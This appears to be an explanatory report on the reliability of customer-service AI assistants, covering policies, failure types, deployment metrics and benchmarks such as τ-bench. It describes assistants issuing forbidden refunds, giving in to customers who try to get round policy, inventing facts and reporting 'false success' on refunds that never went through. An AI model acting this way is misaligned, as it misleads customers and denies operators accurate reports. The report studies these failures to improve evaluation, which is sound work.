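# Reliability of Customer-Facing Conversational AI: Rule-Following, Tone and the Gap Between Demonstration and Deployment

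## How a customer-facing assistant is instructed and how it can fail

Customer-facing conversational AI is software that talks with a company's customers in ordinary language, by text or voice, and often acts on their accounts. Older chatbots followed scripts of menus and recognised phrases. Newer systems run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, so they can respond to requests that nobody foresaw. Companies that use them include Airbnb, Amazon and the Brazilian bank Nubank (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026, *Screen Before You Serve*). The assistant is the system the customer talks to, and the operator is the company that deploys it and writes its rules.

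The ability of these systems has improved faster than their reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They measured reliability separately from ability, checking whether a model behaves the same way on repeated runs, still performs well when conditions change, and gives confidence estimates that match its results. Over that period, reliability improved moderately on simulated customer-service tasks and barely at all on general research tasks. In programming, a person usually reviews a model's work before it takes effect, but a customer-service assistant's answers, including any errors, normally go straight to the customer.

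### One conversation, step by step

Before the model replies, the operator's software assembles one long text for it to work from. The standing part, which the model receives before the customer's first message, is the system prompt. It usually contains the policy, which is the operator's rules on what the assistant may do and say, and under which conditions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the system prompt used at Nubank. It contains general instructions on role and style, the bank's procedures for human agents rewritten as ordered steps, ready-made replies for the model to adapt, descriptions of the available tools, and a running note of what the conversation has established. The software always adds the conversation so far to the text, and can also add documents retrieved from a help centre.

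The model then writes either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a request for company software to do something such as look up a booking or issue a refund. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model takes another turn. A handoff to a human agent is often also a tool call. The model processes a lot of text for each short reply. In *τ-bench*, a widely used test built on simulated customers, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) found that input text made up 95.9% of the cost of running one assistant, mainly because the system prompt was long.

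An invented airline will serve as the example from here on. Its policy borrows from the ones that Yao and colleagues wrote for their test:

1. Match the booking reference and date of birth before discussing or changing a booking.
2. Refund any ticket within 24 hours of purchase. After that, refund only flexible tickets.
3. If the airline cancelled the flight, refund any ticket in full, whenever the customer bought it.
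4. State the amount and wait for a clear yes before issuing a refund. The money reaches the original card in five to seven business days.
5. Hand off to a human agent only when a request falls outside these rules.
6. Be calm and brief.

Petra bought a basic ticket three weeks ago, and the airline has cancelled her flight. She writes that her flight is off and she wants her money back. The assistant asks for her booking reference and date of birth, looks up the booking and finds that both match. The record shows a basic ticket, which rule 2 would exclude from a refund, but the airline cancelled the flight, so rule 3 applies. The assistant tells her that she can have the full 140 euros back on her card and asks whether to go ahead. She agrees, and the assistant makes the refund call. Once the software reports success, the assistant sends a third short message confirming the refund and telling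 her it will take five to seven days.

The same airline can illustrate six ways an assistant can fail. Colm, the second customer, also bought a basic ticket three weeks ago, but his flight is running and he has simply changed his mind.

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forbidden action | The assistant refunds Colm's ticket. |
| Skipped step | The assistant refunds Petra without checking her date of birth or waiting for her yes. |
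| Unsupported statement | The assistant tells Petra that a storm grounded her flight, though no record gives a cause. |
| Promise it cannot keep | The assistant assures Petra that a manager will ring tonight, though it has no means of arranging a call. |
| Wrong tone | Petra gets her refund, wrapped in four chirpy paragraphs. |
| Wrong handoff | The assistant sends Petra's routine refund to a human agent, or keeps Colm talking when he reports a double charge that no rule covers. |

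Whether the software blocks a forbidden refund depends on how the operator built its tools. In the airline half of τ-bench, the cancellation tool does not check the refund conditions, so the refund is prevented only if the model follows the written policy. The software does enforce some other rules. For example, if the model tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error.

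The skipped step is harder to catch, because Petra's refund leaves the same entry in the airline's records as the correct conversation does. Yao and colleagues score an assistant on the final state of the database and on whether its messages contain the required facts, and they acknowledge that an assistant can pass even if it acts without the customer's consent. Rabanser and colleagues instead used a language model to check whole conversations for four kinds of breach: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who try to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach across all the models, and the newest models committed far fewer breaches overall.

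Many failures do not involve defying a rule. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail conversations by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. In over half, the assistant got a detail wrong in a tool call, or gave the customer wrong information or left information out. In a quarter, it misjudged what the rules or the situation called for, and in the rest it dealt with only part of the request. The sample is small and the model is old, but the mix of errors is a reason not to treat every bad outcome as disobedience. False statements and empty promises can also cost the operator money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot.

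An assistant can hand off a case unnecessarily or fail to hand off one that it should, so handoffs need two measures. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports both for an assistant that sorts and routes cases. Precision, the share of handoffs that were warranted, and recall, the share of warranted handoffs that took place, each exceeded 90%. Tone is the hardest of the six to assess. Automated and human ratings in the same evaluation agreed in 76 to 92% of cases on objective criteria, but in only around 60% on qualities such as empathy.

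### Obeying, being right and pleasing the customer

If the airline's database wrongly lists Petra's flight as having flown, an assistant that refuses her refund has followed every instruction and still reached the wrong result. An assistant can also reach the right result without being given the rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's system prompt, its success rate in the retail tests fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its correct results there evidently depended more on common sense than on the written rules. In the airline tests, where the rules are more arbitrary, removing the policy cut success from 33.2% to 10.8%.

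Customer satisfaction is separate from both rule-following and tone. Colm would be delighted with the refund that policy forbids and annoyed by a correct refusal, however calm and brief. An operator that judges the assistant only by customers' ratings will therefore reward some breaches of its own policy. If it measures only compliance, it will not notice when the policy itself is driving people away.

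### From demonstration to deployment

A demonstration shows an assistant handling cases that its makers chose, while a deployed assistant has to handle whatever customers bring. The airline assistant whose code OpenAI has published is a clear example of a demonstration. VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework* describes prepared flows in which a customer changes a seat or cancels a flight. OpenAI's instructions for trying out the code also include the customer's lines. The user types that they are flying from Paris to Austin via New York and that the first leg is late. Mock flight data then shows a five-hour delay, a missed connection and alternatives the next day, and the assistant rebooks the trip.

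A demonstration controls nearly everything that could go wrong. The developers built the assistant for the request, the customer cooperates and gives all the relevant facts in one sentence, the records are clean and match what the customer says, and the assistant only has to succeed once. Real customers are less forthcoming. In Nubank's sample of live conversations about card deliveries, Alcobaça and colleagues found that 89% contained no more than fifty words from the customer. Customers also word the same request differently, asking to cancel a subscription or to end a plan, and engineers migrate the databases and change the data formats that the assistant relies on. Rabanser and colleagues imitated some of this by injecting tool faults, altering formats and paraphrasing instructions. Most models coped well with the faults and the new formats. The models differed most on the paraphrased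 instructions, although paraphrasing looks like the mildest of the three changes.

Even a low failure rate produces many failures when an assistant handles thousands of conversations. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demonstration which works 90% of the time has reached only "the first nine", and that each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He was talking about fields where failure has serious consequences, above all self-driving. A botched seat change is less serious than a car crash, but the same arithmetic applies. An airline with 10,000 conversations a day would see 1,000 failures at 90% reliability and ten at 99.9%. For this reason, some tests report pass^k, the probability that an assistant succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts.

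### What operators measure

Once an assistant is live, most conversations have no reference answer to check against, so operators rely on what they can count. One such measure is the automation rate, the share of conversations that close without a human agent. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 45% for a system at T-Tech. This rate includes conversations in which the customer never answers the last message, and if that customer writes again later, a new conversation begins. Because the rate does not show whether cases were handled correctly, human reviewers separately scored conversations without knowing which system had produced them. Nubank uses a similar measure, the self-service rate, which is the share of sessions in which the customer completes the case without asking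 for a person.

Vendors define resolution by what they can observe, although it ought to mean that the customer's problem is gone. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its assistant, Fin. It counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer indicates that the answer helped, and as assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a resolution is also assumed when a frustrated customer gives up after an answer. Silence after a clarifying question does not count as a resolution.

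The definition of a resolution can also change. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes contained resolutions, in which no human stepped in and no follow-up came, from verified ones, in which further signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome. Until May 2026 only verified resolutions counted towards the headline rate; now both do. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 200 are contained, the old formula gives 40% and the new one 60%. Zendesk warned its clients to expect a rise and still bills only for verified resolutions, but comparing a rate from this autumn with one recorded last winter will show an improvement even if the service is unchanged.

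One check on this is repeat contact, the share of customers who return with the same problem within a set period. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a post on Intercom's forum, a user asked the company for this figure because even a customer who confirms an answer may later find that it was wrong. Intercom cancels the charge when someone reopens the same conversation, but if the customer phones instead, the case may still count as resolved. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), another user asked whether any company tracks such cases. Two forum posts don't show how often this happens, but the definition of a resolution allows it.

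The remaining measures come from customer surveys. For a customer satisfaction score, customers answer a short survey after the conversation on a scale from dissatisfied to satisfied. For the net promoter score, they rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the company. The score is the percentage of promoters (9 or 10) minus the percentage of detractors (0 to 6), so it runs from −100 to 100. For the transactional version, tNPS, customers answer the same question right after a single interaction.

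Surveys record only the views of people who answer them. In *Creating a reliable metric*, Bain, the consultancy that co-owns the net promoter trademark, gives the example of a company where a fifth of customers respond and give a score of 50. If the other four-fifths would have scored −40, the true figure is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−40), or −22. Bain also describes a call-centre manager who surveyed only customers whose cases had ended in their favour. With an assistant, an operator can raise satisfaction more subtly by sending hard cases and angry customers straight to human agents, though Gupta and colleagues point out that this lowers the self-service rate. Satisfaction scores and self-service rates therefore mean little unless they are read together.

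### What an A/B test can establish

A company that changes its assistant in March and sees better figures in April cannot tell whether the change caused the improvement, since the customers and their problems may have changed too. An A/B test avoids this problem by randomly assigning live customers to the old or new version over the same period. The two groups then differ only by chance and in the version they used, and statistical methods can estimate how much of the difference in results chance could explain.

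When Nubank tried a different model in its card assistant, Alcobaça and colleagues measured a rise of 8.82 percentage points in self-service, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.95 to 9.69. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain that rise. The difference in tNPS was −1.21 points, with an interval from −3.97 to 1.55. They rightly report no statistically significant change in tNPS, but this doesn't show that it stayed the same, since a loss of more than three points would also fit the data.

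Such a test shows how the whole change affected the measured outcomes for the customers who took part. It cannot separate the effects of a new model and a new prompt introduced together, and it cannot detect anything the operator does not record. For example, if a new version of the airline's assistant began to grant refunds like Colm's, self-service and satisfaction might both go up. A test can also miss rare but serious failures. The self-service comparison at Nubank had a sample of about 8,400, so a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten thousand might well not appear in it.

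The method also exposes customers in the test to any faults in the new version. Gupta and colleagues report that Nubank limits this exposure by starting each version on about 1% of traffic and by using scores from offline tests to reject unpromising versions.

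## Four explanations of why deployed assistants fall short

People who build, test and regulate customer-facing assistants disagree about why these assistants do worse with real customers than demonstrations and tests suggest. Some blame the language model, while others blame the rules and software around it, the tests that come before launch, or the operator's own aims. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so the diagnosis can determine, for example, whether an operator waits for the next model release or starts rewriting its own rules now.

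### The models are not yet good enough

The simplest explanation is that language models do not reliably follow their instructions, and that better models will. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), researchers at Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service assistants, argue for this explanation in *The Instruction Gap*. They use "instruction gap" to mean that a model can be good at general tasks and still struggle to follow one company's rules on subject matter, format, tone and procedure. They gave 13 models identical instructions so that differences in compliance would come from the models rather than the wording.

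One suggested explanation is that the operator's instructions compete for the model's attention with long passages of retrieved text. Models tend to make poor use of material in the middle of a long input, and they may process an instruction but fail to apply it in the reply. The airline's six rules are short, but real system prompts are far longer. Tripathi and colleagues believe that better training helps, as does stronger reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. A model that could attend to all of its input would make fewer mistakes without any work by the operator.

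If this is right, an operator that swaps in a newer model and changes nothing else should see every kind of failure become rarer with live customers, and this should continue with each new generation of models. It would count against the explanation if failures levelled off while models kept improving at other things, or if most of the remaining failures were ones that a careful person given the same rules would also make.

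Tripathi and colleagues tested single answers to single questions, with no tool calls or customer replies, so their argument applies more directly to how an assistant words its answers than to whether it issues the right refunds. Customers' expectations also matter. The Mainebiz opinion piece *Customer service in age of AI illustrates erosion of human support* argues that they have risen faster than the technology's capability. If so, a better assistant could make fewer mistakes and still disappoint people more.

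### The system around the model is badly specified

Many engineers who run these assistants would first look at what the operator gave the model to work with. Gupta and colleagues, who built Nubank's assistants, say that developers commonly make the mistake of starting with the prompt and adding the infrastructure later. They recommend first building the software that identifies the customer, carries out actions and records them, because it will outlast any particular model.

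The main principle of Nubank's engineers is to "compose deterministic flows in code, not in prompts", where a deterministic flow is one that runs the same steps in the same order every time. Suppose answering a delivery question requires both the courier's tracking data and the company's own order record. If the model has to make two tool calls, it can make them in the wrong order or lose the first result before it gets the second. The engineers instead write a single tool that fetches both, and they save the model for work that needs judgement.

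The same reasoning applies to details that a demonstration rarely exposes. A model has only written descriptions of a company's tools to work from, so a vague description leads it to supply the wrong details, call the tool at the wrong time or misread the result. Gupta and colleagues therefore include examples in each description and say when not to use the tool. Their tools return only the fields that the model needs, since a raw database record may contain dozens of others that could distract it. They also make every action safe to repeat, because a model that gets an unclear response may repeat the action and, without that protection, could send Petra her 140 euros twice.

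A vague policy is harder to fix than a vague tool description. The airline's rule 3 grants a refund if the airline cancelled the flight, but the policy does not define a cancellation. Two conscientious human agents might disagree about whether moving a morning flight to the evening counts, but they could ask a supervisor or remember what the desk did last time. The assistant has only the text, and a more capable model would not help because nobody has decided whether such a change is a cancellation.

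On this view, clearer rules and more checks in code should remove a large share of failures without a change of model, and a modest model in a well-built system should outperform a stronger one that relies on loosely written instructions. The view would be doubtful if models broke clear, complete rules about as often as vague ones, or if moving checks into code replaced one kind of failure with another. Gupta and colleagues present their principles as lessons from experience, which makes them credible as engineering advice but does not establish how much of the improvement an operator could have gained by buying a better model.

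### The tests are too easy

An assistant may have been mediocre all along, and its operator may find out only after launch because the tests made it look better than it was. This explains the operator's surprise better than it explains the assistant's failures. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that customer-service tests have a weakness familiar from robotics, where a machine that works well in simulation often does worse in the physical world.

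Most such tests use a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer from a written brief stating what the customer wants and under which conditions. Zhou and colleagues argue that this creates an "easy mode" because simulated users are too cooperative and too alike. They give all the relevant information at the start, show little real uncertainty and, when the assistant makes a mistake, try something else where a person would object. An assistant can therefore pass without having to draw the facts out of a confused customer or recover from an argument.

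The grading can mislead as well. A rule-based grader typically compares the final state of the database with an expected one. Zhou and colleagues object that this can reject a valid solution that the test's designers did not foresee, and that it gives a completed request and a correct refusal the same mark, although the two are very different for the customer. Such a grader also does not measure how much effort the conversation took or whether the customer would use the assistant again. Some tests use a language model to judge these things, which can add a second source of leniency. Developers who tune an assistant against such a test may improve it for simulated customers who do not behave like real ones. Zhou and colleagues do not expect better models alone to solve this, because a more capable model does not necessarily simulate a customer more realistically.

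If this explanation is right, success should fall when real people replace simulated ones and the model, policy and tools stay the same. A stronger version of the explanation is that tests also mislead operators about which of two assistants is better. Suppose that assistant A scores 80% in testing and 60% with customers, while assistant B scores 85% and 65%. The test overstates both results by 20 points, but an operator who used it to choose between them would still choose the better one. If the live results were reversed, the operator would choose the worse one. Evidence that test scores rise and fall with live results would therefore count against the stronger version but not against the weaker one.

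### Operators aim at the wrong target

The remaining explanation is that an assistant can work exactly as the company wants and still serve customers badly, because the company's aim is to close conversations cheaply. In *Why AI Makes Customer Service Worse*, an opinion article for TIME, the computer scientist Francine Berman (2026) argues that algorithmic efficiency is no substitute for human empathy and judgement. Robert M. Kaplan of Stanford goes further in an opinion piece for the news site Lookout. Kaplan accepts that AI can answer routine questions well, but thinks companies too often deploy it as a barrier between customers and the people who could help them. The company saves money, while customers spend time repeating information and trying to reach someone who can help.

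Consumer regulators have made similar arguments since before the current generation of assistants. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote in *Chatbots in consumer finance* that financial institutions had introduced chatbots largely to reduce the cost of human agents, and it expected the financial incentives to replace agents to remain strong. It advised firms not to make a chatbot the main channel when it clearly cannot meet customers' needs. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that Samuel Levine, New York City's commissioner for consumer protection, told reporters in October 2026 that companies had "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI would probably make matters worse. He was presenting a proposed rule that would give customers the option of talking to a person.

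This can happen without anyone at the company wishing customers ill. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI fix what's wrong with customer service*, Christian Terwiesch, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, describes a trade-off between cost and quality. He gives the example of champagne and a back massage, which would make a customer very happy but would be ruinously expensive, so every operator has to settle for less. Problems begin when an operator tracks savings closely but barely measures quality. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes an assistant that its operator judges mainly by how many conversations never reach an employee. By that measure, as with Intercom's assumed resolutions, a customer who gives up can count as a success.

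Companies sometimes obstruct customers deliberately. In CXM Today's *Automating bad customer service just gives you faster bad customer service*, a seller of customer-service AI, writing against their own commercial interest, blames commercial or finance departments for deciding that customers will stay if leaving is tiresome enough. The seller points out that AI cannot repair a bad refund policy and will only apply it faster and to more people.

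If operators' aims are the main cause, closed conversations should rise without a matching rise in solved problems. Two companies with the same model but different targets should treat their customers differently, and service should improve when a company changes its targets, even if the software stays the same. A better model might even do harm, because it could be more persuasive in getting customers to give up. The explanation would be weaker if closed conversations and independently checked solutions rose together, or if operators that closely track repeat contact and satisfaction had as many failures as those that ignore them.

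Bad service also costs operators money, so competition should discourage them from neglecting their customers. Gupta and colleagues observe that a single poor interaction can erode trust and drive a customer away, and that in banking one wrong action can cause a large loss. This pressure is weakest where customers cannot easily switch. An airline that has already taken payment for a ticket has less to fear from an unhappy passenger than a shop that hopes for another sale next week.

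### One failure with four causes

All four explanations can apply to a single conversation. Suppose the invented airline has moved Ines's flight by nine hours. She bought a basic ticket three weeks ago, and she writes that she can't make the new time and asks for a refund. The assistant checks her identity, finds a basic ticket for a flight that is still running, and refuses under rule 2.

A more capable model might have noticed that the rules do not cover a change this large and handed Ines to a human agent under rule 5. A better policy would have specified whether such a change counts as a cancellation. Before launch, the airline tested the case with a simulated user who gave both departure times and asked whether a nine-hour change amounted to a cancellation. Ines does not know that she needs to ask this. She closes the chat, the airline records the conversation as one that needed no human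 agent, and nobody reviews it.

It is more useful to ask how many failures each remedy would remove, and at what cost, than to argue over which of these was the real cause. The remedies also depend on one another. As long as the airline counts Ines's conversation as a success, it has no reason to clarify rule 3, test on real people or pay for a better model.

### Where the explanations disagree

Everyone can accept that newer models make fewer mistakes, but people disagree about the failures that remain. Those who blame the model expect these failures to keep shrinking, while those who blame the specification expect them to occur mostly where rules are missing or tools are poor. A fair comparison would change only the model, which operators seldom do because switching models is a natural time to rewrite the prompt.

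**Does external structure beat a better model?** A refund tool coded to run only when the date of birth matches will block every mismatch, whereas a model given the same rule in prose will probably follow it, but may not. However, software can enforce only what it can check. It can stop Colm's refund, but it has no simple way to detect an invented storm or a chirpy tone, and it will act on a wrong database record every time. The answer may therefore depend on the kind of failure, with structure helping most to prevent forbidden actions and skipped steps.

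**Do test scores carry over to live traffic?** Two of the sources appear to contradict each other. Gupta and colleagues maintain that their offline scores reliably predict results in production, while Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated users inflate success. They may both be right, because they are discussing different tests. Gupta and colleagues describe testing at Nubank, which can draw on real conversations from its own service and checks its LLM judges, the language models that grade conversations, against human raters. Zhou and colleagues examine τ-bench, a public test with simulated customers. It remains unclear how far an operator with only a simulated user and a generic score can share Nubank's confidence in offline testing.

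**Does closing a conversation mean solving the problem?** The answer affects the other three questions, because operators often judge a new model, procedure or test by its effect on the automation rate. Unless they also find out what happened to customers afterwards, they cannot tell, even with an A/B test, whether an assistant is solving more problems or making more customers give up.

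## How rule-following is scored in simulated customer service

Most public evidence on whether newer models follow an operator's rules more reliably comes from simulated customer service, especially τ-bench and its successors. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service assistants, released τ-bench in June 2024. The benchmark's scores are hard to interpret because a pass shows only that the assistant met the conditions the grader checks, and some failures come from errors in the test.

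### One task from start to finish

The assistant in a τ-bench task receives a written policy as its system prompt and a set of tools for reading and changing a company's records. The retail tasks have 15 tools and a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The airline tasks have 13 tools and a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The assistant can reach the database only through the tools and has no access to the brief that describes what the customer wants.

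In an example retail task from Yao and colleagues, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also sad and in debt, and keeps her messages very short. A simulated user plays Davis from this description. It sees the messages but not the tool calls, and ends the conversation by sending a stop signal.

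The task is difficult because the policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The assistant has to look up the prices, tell Davis that she must choose, give her both figures, wait for her answer and then make a single call that returns the bottle. Afterwards, a program compares the final database with the one that this call alone would produce, and searches the assistant's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The assistant passes if the databases are identical and both figures appear, with no partial credit.

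This method needs no human or LLM judge, but it works only if each brief allows exactly one correct outcome. If Davis had no stated preference, the simulated user might choose the return on one run and the exchange on the next, and the grader would fail a good conversation. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an assistant on each brief, read the transcript and reworded the brief until they were sure it was unambiguous. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones that assistants rarely or never passed.

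GPT-4o did best of the 12 models tested in 2024, passing 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 20.0% and 10.8%.

### Counting repeated attempts

An assistant with a 61% success rate might always succeed on 61% of requests and always fail the rest, or it might have a 61% chance of succeeding on every request. The measure pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, distinguishes these cases. Let p be the chance that the assistant succeeds on a given task. If attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts is p^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks. When k = 1, pass^k is the ordinary success rate.

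Nobody knows p, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. It is tempting to estimate p^k as (c/n)^k, but for k above 1 this comes out too high on average, because a lucky run of successes raises the result by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it. Yao and colleagues instead use

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Any k of the n attempts are k independent attempts, so the chance that all of them succeeded is exactly p^k. The formula gives the fraction of all such groups that contain no failure, which is therefore right on average. Suppose an assistant succeeds in three of four attempts and k is 2. The four attempts form six pairs, and three of those pairs contain no failure, so the estimate is 50%. Squaring three-quarters would have given 56%.

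Two assistants at the invented airline could have the same average success rate but different pass^8 scores. The first succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of request, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. The second always succeeds on half of the requests and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^8, or 58%. Either assistant would fail in one conversation in ten. The first is equally likely to fail on every kind of request, so the operator has no riskier kind to single out. The second fails only on one half of the requests, so an operator that can recognise them, say because they all involve partly used tickets, can send them to human agents.

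For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when the assistant is equally likely to succeed at every task. GPT-4o averaged 61.2% on retail tasks, which would give a pass^8 of about 2% if the rate were the same for every task. Its actual pass^8 was just under 25%, so its failures were heavily concentrated in certain tasks.

Programmers often use the opposite measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where someone can test several attempts and keep one that runs. Petra gets only one conversation, so a refund the assistant would have given her on another try doesn't help her.

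Even the best current models score lower when they have to be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouping each question with three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. The top score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

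The drop is less surprising given that four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 89% of the time. The questions involve no policy, tools or conversation, and 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well an assistant would handle refunds. But by the same arithmetic, an assistant that handled 97% of contacts correctly would, if its errors were independent, fail about one in nine customers at least once over four contacts.

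### Harder versions of the test

The successors to τ-bench add new difficulties. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers can use tools themselves, as people do when a phone company talks them through fixing a fault. Models did markedly worse when they had to guide a customer through part of the work than when they could do all of it themselves.

In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which added a test of company knowledge and a test of voice. In the original τ-bench, the whole policy fits in the system prompt. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an invented bank whose products and procedures fill 698 documents. Its 97 tasks require an average of about 19 documents and nearly ten tool calls each. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an assistant that hasn't found the right document cannot take the required action.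 In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the assistant to cancel it.

GPT-5.2 had the best single-attempt score in the original study, at 25.5%, and no model exceeded 13.4% on pass^4. Shi and colleagues then gave the models exactly the documents each task required, which removed the need to search. The highest score, from Claude Opus 4.5, rose only to 39.7%. Two reviewers had confirmed that each task was solvable from those documents alone, so the models failed most tasks even with complete rules. This is evidence against the view that failures come mainly from missing or vague specifications.

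Newer models score much higher. Artificial Analysis' independently run *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Differences in how the testers let models search the documents could explain some of the rise, but they are unlikely to explain a doubling of the score.

AI systems complete fewer of the same tasks by voice than by text. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 tasks from the retail, airline and telecom tests. GPT-5 passed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice systems passed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. Much of the drop from text to clear audio seems to come from the lack of time to reason, since text models that don't reason before answering passed only about 54%. Accents alone reduced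 the performance of xAI's system by 38% relative to clear audio, but hardly affected Google's.

According to Sierra's announcement of τ³-Bench, failures often begin with the identity check. If the assistant mishears one letter of a name or a booking reference, it cannot find the customer's record or complete any later step. These voice systems date from late 2025 and early 2026. Barres, one of the test's designers, wrote in May 2026 that voice systems had closed most of the gap to non-reasoning text models in about eight months.

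### Errors in the answer key

Some failures in τ-bench were not the assistant's fault. Yao and colleagues first examined 40 failed retail conversations and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's brief, which they then corrected. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from the Princeton University project behind the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, shows that the airline half was much worse, with known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks.

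A companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes the faults. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details or the wrong type of value. Some briefs are ambiguous, and others refer to dates that have already passed, so the assistant cannot do what the customer asks. The most damaging keys contradict the policy, for example by requiring the assistant to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so the assistant can pass only by breaking the policy. The equivalent at the invented airline would be a key that required a refund for Colm, who has merely changed his mind.

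The best score on all 50 tasks is 58.8%, and on the 26 sound tasks it is 83.1%. If the same model achieved both scores, it passed only about a third of the faulty tasks. Anyone who saw the leading models stall below 60% on the original test alone might reasonably have concluded that rule-following had stopped improving. Wrong answer keys also distort pass^k. An assistant fails a task with an impossible answer on every attempt, so its failures seem concentrated in particular kinds of request when the test is actually causing them.

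Sierra has since corrected many of the tasks, using an audit by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic and others. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods that uses the test, counts more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks, which originally numbered 165. The corrections make new scores more trustworthy but harder to compare with old ones. Tasks from a public test can also end up in the systems being tested. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew the results of one assistant design because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the test.

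### What the final database leaves out

Even with a perfect answer key, comparing databases detects only changes to the records. When the assistant correctly refuses Colm a refund, the database doesn't change, but it also wouldn't change if the assistant insulted him, invented a law against refunds or read him another passenger's travel plans. Unless the task also requires particular facts in the reply, an assistant that did nothing would pass.

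Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how much this hides. The researchers, from the travel-technology company Amadeus, had GPT-5 read complete transcripts of τ-bench conversations by three models, together with the policy and the expected outcome. GPT-5 checked whether the assistant's actions complied with the policy, whether its statements about the policy were true, whether the facts it gave matched the records, and whether it had done what it claimed. It also checked whether the assistant had respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question.

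Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as successes contained at least one violation. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes without violations, pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%. GPT-5's violations were spread across policy, execution and the customer's wishes, while Mistral Large 3's were mainly statements that did not match the records or the policy.

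These figures need some care, because an unanswered question disqualifies a conversation just as an unauthorised refund does, and because GPT-5 judged its own conversations as well as those of other models. The Princeton project's compliance check, which covers fewer kinds of breach, gives scores from 0.67 for the weakest model to 0.99 for the strongest. Both results can be right, since a recent model may almost never make a forbidden change and still quite often tell a customer something untrue or leave a question unanswered.

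All three models in the study by Cao and colleagues received perfect marks for tone, but the criterion required only professional language that did not dismiss the customer. A long, overly cheerful reply could still meet it.

The assistant can also tell the customer that the job is done when the database shows otherwise, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls "false success". A database check marks these conversations as failures, but it gives them the same zero as conversations in which the assistant admits that the refund did not go through. If the assistant admits the problem, Petra can ask for a human agent at once, whereas a false confirmation leaves her waiting a week for money that nobody has sent. LLM judges that read the conversation systematically missed such cases, which is a reason to check the assistant's claims against the company's records.

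### Reading the conversation and the records together

*VAmoS Bench* (2026), by Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, tests telephone assistants using a fictional bank whose assistant, Riley, can freeze, cancel, activate or replace customers' cards. Before Riley discusses an account, the caller must give the last four digits of a card, a name, and either the address or the phone number on file. If any detail does not match, Riley must reveal nothing and refer the caller to a published number. An LLM judge reads the conversation, along with every tool call and its result, and checks them against written pass conditions for each of 100 scenarios.

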